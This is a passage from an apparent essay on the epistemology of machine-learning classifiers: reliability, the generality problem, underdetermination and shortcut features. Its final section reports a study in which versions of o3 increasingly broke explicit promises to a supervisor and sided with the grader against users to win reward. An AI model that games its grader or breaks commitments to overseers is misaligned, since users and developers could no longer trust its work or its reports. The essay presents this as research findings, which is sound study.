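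This rarely helps with a trained classifier. Most classifiers give the same label every time they receive the same film, so their mistakes recur and count as systematic. The test also requires knowing that the label was wrong, which the doctor with a new film does not know.

For systematic errors, Durán proposes limiting the claim of reliability to stated conditions. For example, a face recognition program may be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people wearing masks. Sometimes an indicator of reliability is missing. Nobody had checked whether the program NarxCare could tell pets' prescriptions from their owners', and it wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

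This reply protects reliabilism as a theory, since an algorithm can remain reliable within its limits. It is less useful to the person who receives the first serious error, because those limits may not yet be known. Before the pandemic, few people would have listed masks as an exception, and the hospital can exclude portable films only after noticing that they are a problem.

### Which cases count towards reliability?

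Once we limit reliability to certain conditions, we have to decide which ones. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that we can describe broadly or narrowly, and each description may have a different success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 100 of the hospital's 200 portable films "normal", with five errors, and the other 100 "enlarged heart", with 75 errors. If the doctor's film is a portable one labelled "normal", all of these descriptions fit her belief:

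| What the doctor does | How often she is right |
|---|---|
| Believes the classifier about a film | 99% |
| Believes it about a portable film | 60% |
| Believes it when it labels a portable film "normal" | 95% |
| Believes it about this particular film | 0% or 100% |

This is close to the reference class problem from the previous section, but the groups now consist of beliefs and the ways people form them. The narrowest description makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified, so the theory can no longer distinguish justification from truth. The broadest description also fails, because almost no image classifier is reliable across every possible image, including overturned buses and static.

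Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that any claim of reliability needs a method for choosing the range of cases. He proposes counting only cases where the input is similar to the actual one and the answer is, or should have been, similar too. The good record must also not be an accident. Someone who adds instead of multiplying gets 2 × 2 right, but we can't pick out that case just because the method works there, so nearby cases such as 2 × 3 have to count too.

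This helps the doctor, because it replaces the 99% with a figure for films like hers. But including cases where the answer should have been similar can be misleading. Among portable films, the classifier correctly labelled 95 "normal", wrongly labelled five "normal", and failed to give that label to 75 that should have received it. Counting all of them gives a success rate of 95 out of 175, or about 54%. That figure is useful for judging how well the classifier handles normal portable films. But the doctor's film has already been labelled "normal", and 95% of such labels on portable films are right, so the 75 false alarms are not evidence against hers.

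Someone also has to choose a measure of similarity, and the section on nearby examples showed how much depends on that choice. A reliabilist may answer that the doctor's belief is justified as long as similar cases do turn out well, whether or not anyone has measured this. That may be an acceptable theory of justification, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether her own belief is justified.

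Virani and colleagues reject overall accuracy as a justification for a single prediction, because it cannot reveal that this prediction is unreliable, and look for support among nearby training examples instead. The doctor should indeed not rely on the 99% once she knows that the film is portable. But the neighbours' labels are also a record of other cases, though a more specific one. And we know how far to trust their system's "I know" output only from its accuracy on test data, which is again an average. Unless we can prove a label from assumptions, any evidence for it, including a radiologist's opinion, depends on the record of some group of cases.

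### Stakes, users and the right to object

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable black box can justify a belief, but argue that it can't morally justify a serious decision about a person. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its score reflects averages over large groups, so it can't explain why a particular person is likely to reoffend. A prisoner also can't argue with the program or tell it about mitigating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want human procedures around such programs, so that people can challenge a decision and someone is answerable for it.

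A reliabilist can accept all this, because it concerns what a court may do with a belief, not whether the belief is justified. But the right to object also helps the court reach the correct answer. If a defendant shows that his earlier arrest was a case of mistaken identity, the court learns something that the program did not use, and the old average no longer applies to him.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, propose changes to computational reliabilism. They begin with the user, because the process that produces a belief includes the person as well as the program. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so a police officer who does not know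 this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. The reliability of the process can therefore depend on who uses the output.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. Their example is a man who believes his bank opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would cost him a small fine, we may say that he knows it, but if it would be a disaster, we expect him to check first. Similarly, a label that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for the doctor to sort old films into a teaching collection, but she needs 99% to send a patient home if an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, as in the section on selective prediction.

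Some philosophers, as Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge, deny that stakes affect knowledge or justification. They would say that the evidence supports "normal" equally in both cases, and that only the sensible action changes. The doctor should refer the patient on either view, so the disagreement has little practical effect.

Where the doctor gets her own grounds for trusting the program matters more. Schmidt and Blatt say that most users can't assess a complex system themselves and have to rely on independent certifiers. The certifiers need to know the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and the measures they have taken. Such certification answers the worry about Norman, because the doctor would have evidence that her method is reliable. But if the certifier reports only an average accuracy, the certificate is no more informative about her film than the developer's 99%. A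 certificate that listed portable films as a weakness would be much more useful.

### When two equally good models disagree

The argument from underdetermination challenges the idea that minimising error supports a particular answer. Suppose two classifiers have the same training and test error, but one labels a chest X-ray "normal" and the other labels it "enlarged heart". If minimising error is a reason to believe the first label, it is an equally good reason to believe the second. The labels can't both be right, so minimising error gives no reason to prefer either.

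In the blood test example, two cutoffs can both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about any patient whose value lies between them. Empirical risk minimisation allows either cutoff, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's description of the method includes an arbitrary rule for breaking such ties. If the program had chosen the lower cutoff because it came first in a list, that order would be the only reason a patient between the two cutoffs was labelled "ill".

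Larger models have the same problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained several image models under a constraint that forced them to compute different functions, and they found useful features that ordinary training had ignored. The paper concludes that we can't use accuracy on familiar data to choose a model for a new setting without further assumptions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work on medical and language models that performed identically in training but differently in use.

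A defender can reply that disagreement defeats a reason without showing that there was never one. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 1% and disagree on 1% of films. With only two possible labels, exactly one of them is wrong on every disputed film. These films account for half of their combined errors, so the rest must come from films that both get wrong, which make up 0.5% of the total. The doctor's position is therefore:

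| What she knows | How often the first classifier is right |
|---|---|
| Only its own record | 99% |
| The second classifier agrees | About 99.5% |
| The second classifier disagrees | 50% |

When two witnesses with excellent records contradict each other, we stop relying on either of them on that point, but we don't conclude that testimony is worthless. Similarly, the classifier's 99% accuracy gave the doctor a reason to believe the label until the doctor learned something more specific.

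However, the critic can always define a second classifier that is identical to the first, except that it gives the opposite label for the doctor's film. If exactly the same film will never appear again, both classifiers have the same error rate. The critic can do this for any film, so every prediction seems to be in dispute.

This version of the argument proves too much. For each of the 10,000 test films, we can construct a rival classifier that reverses only that film's label. The original classifier is right on 99% of these films, so 99% of the rivals would be wrong about the label they reversed. We therefore have good evidence against a rival of this kind, even though its overall error rate is no higher than the original's.

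The reply works, but it changes what supports the label. The rival classifier meets the objective as well as the original does, so the support for the original's label comes from the record of the whole training procedure, including the network's design and the algorithm that fitted it. In one study from the previous section, changing only the random starting weights led the same procedure to produce conflicting labels for half the breast ultrasounds. The reply can't be used for such images, because the procedure's overall record doesn't show which network is right about them.

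### Right answers from the wrong feature

A classifier can also achieve a low error rate by relying on features its developers didn't intend it to use. In a well-known example from 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. They had deliberately chosen training photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so the example shows that such a mistake is possible but not how common it is.

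Others have found the same problem in models that nobody had designed to fail. One classifier for pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Suppose two hospitals each supply half the films, and 90% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 10% at the second. A classifier that ignores the lungs and labels every film from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every film from the second "healthy" is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every healthy patient at the first and every ill patient at the second.

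*Right for the Wrong Reasons* describes a similar failure in BERT, an early language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did well on the standard test partly by checking whether the sentences used the same words, which fails for pairs like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". On a test built from such pairs, its accuracy fell to chance.

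*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tries to measure this kind of dependence with a "justification deficit", the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit. The paper concludes that a model can predict successfully without meeting the standards for a justified prediction.

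These experiments show that a model can be highly accurate without using the right features. They do not show that a given prediction is wrong, since a model that identifies a wolf by the snow around it has still classified it correctly. A reliabilist can add that a feature may be a good guide without being a cause, just as we are right to expect a storm when the barometer falls, though the fall does not cause it. Problems arise when the feature no longer predicts the label, as with a husky in snow. For X-rays, it is also hard to measure how far a model falls short of using the right features, because nobody has a complete account of which ones are causally relevant.

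Knowing which feature a model used can still help with a single case. If we know that the classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, we can distrust the label "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) similarly identifies the internal features that cause a language model's answers on familiar inputs, then uses them to predict whether the model will be right on unfamiliar ones. Such a prediction can warn a user about one answer, but we have to measure the accuracy of these predictions on test cases.

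A larger model can stop relying on misleading patterns only if its training data contain cases where those patterns and the true causal structure give different answers. The discussion in the online essay *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* includes an argument that misleading patterns are shallow, so a model that captures its data more fully should discard them and keep the true causal structure. But if every wolf in the data stands in snow, a rule about snow fits perfectly and is simpler than a rule about fur and ears. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that ordinary training favours simple rules over causally correct ones.

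### Answers aimed at the grader

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such a model learns to do the intended task or to satisfy the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both kinds of model give the same outputs, so a good score doesn't show which kind training has produced.

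The researchers therefore made the two goals conflict. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copies follow neither the grader's preferences nor the leaders', they should break the promise about equally often.

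| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied in strength between tests. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 points.

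These results weaken the case for trusting a model's answer because the model did well in training. It may have scored well by giving the answers the grader rewarded, and the user may want something else. The results do not show that any particular answer is wrong. If the grader rewards correct answers to arithmetic questions, a model that aims for reward has good reason to give correct ones. Nor do the figures show how often a released model would behave as these versions of o3 did, because these versions came from a training run without safety training.

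The objective used to train the hospital's X-ray classifier has a similar weakness, although the classifier has no beliefs about a grader. Training rewards agreement with the diagnoses that radiologists recorded, not with the patients' actual condition. If the radiologists missed 5% of enlarged hearts, a classifier that reproduced their records perfectly would miss the same ones. Its measured test error would still be zero if the same radiologists had labelled the test films. This problem does not arise when a sound program checks a model's proof of a theorem, because the program accepts only valid proofs.
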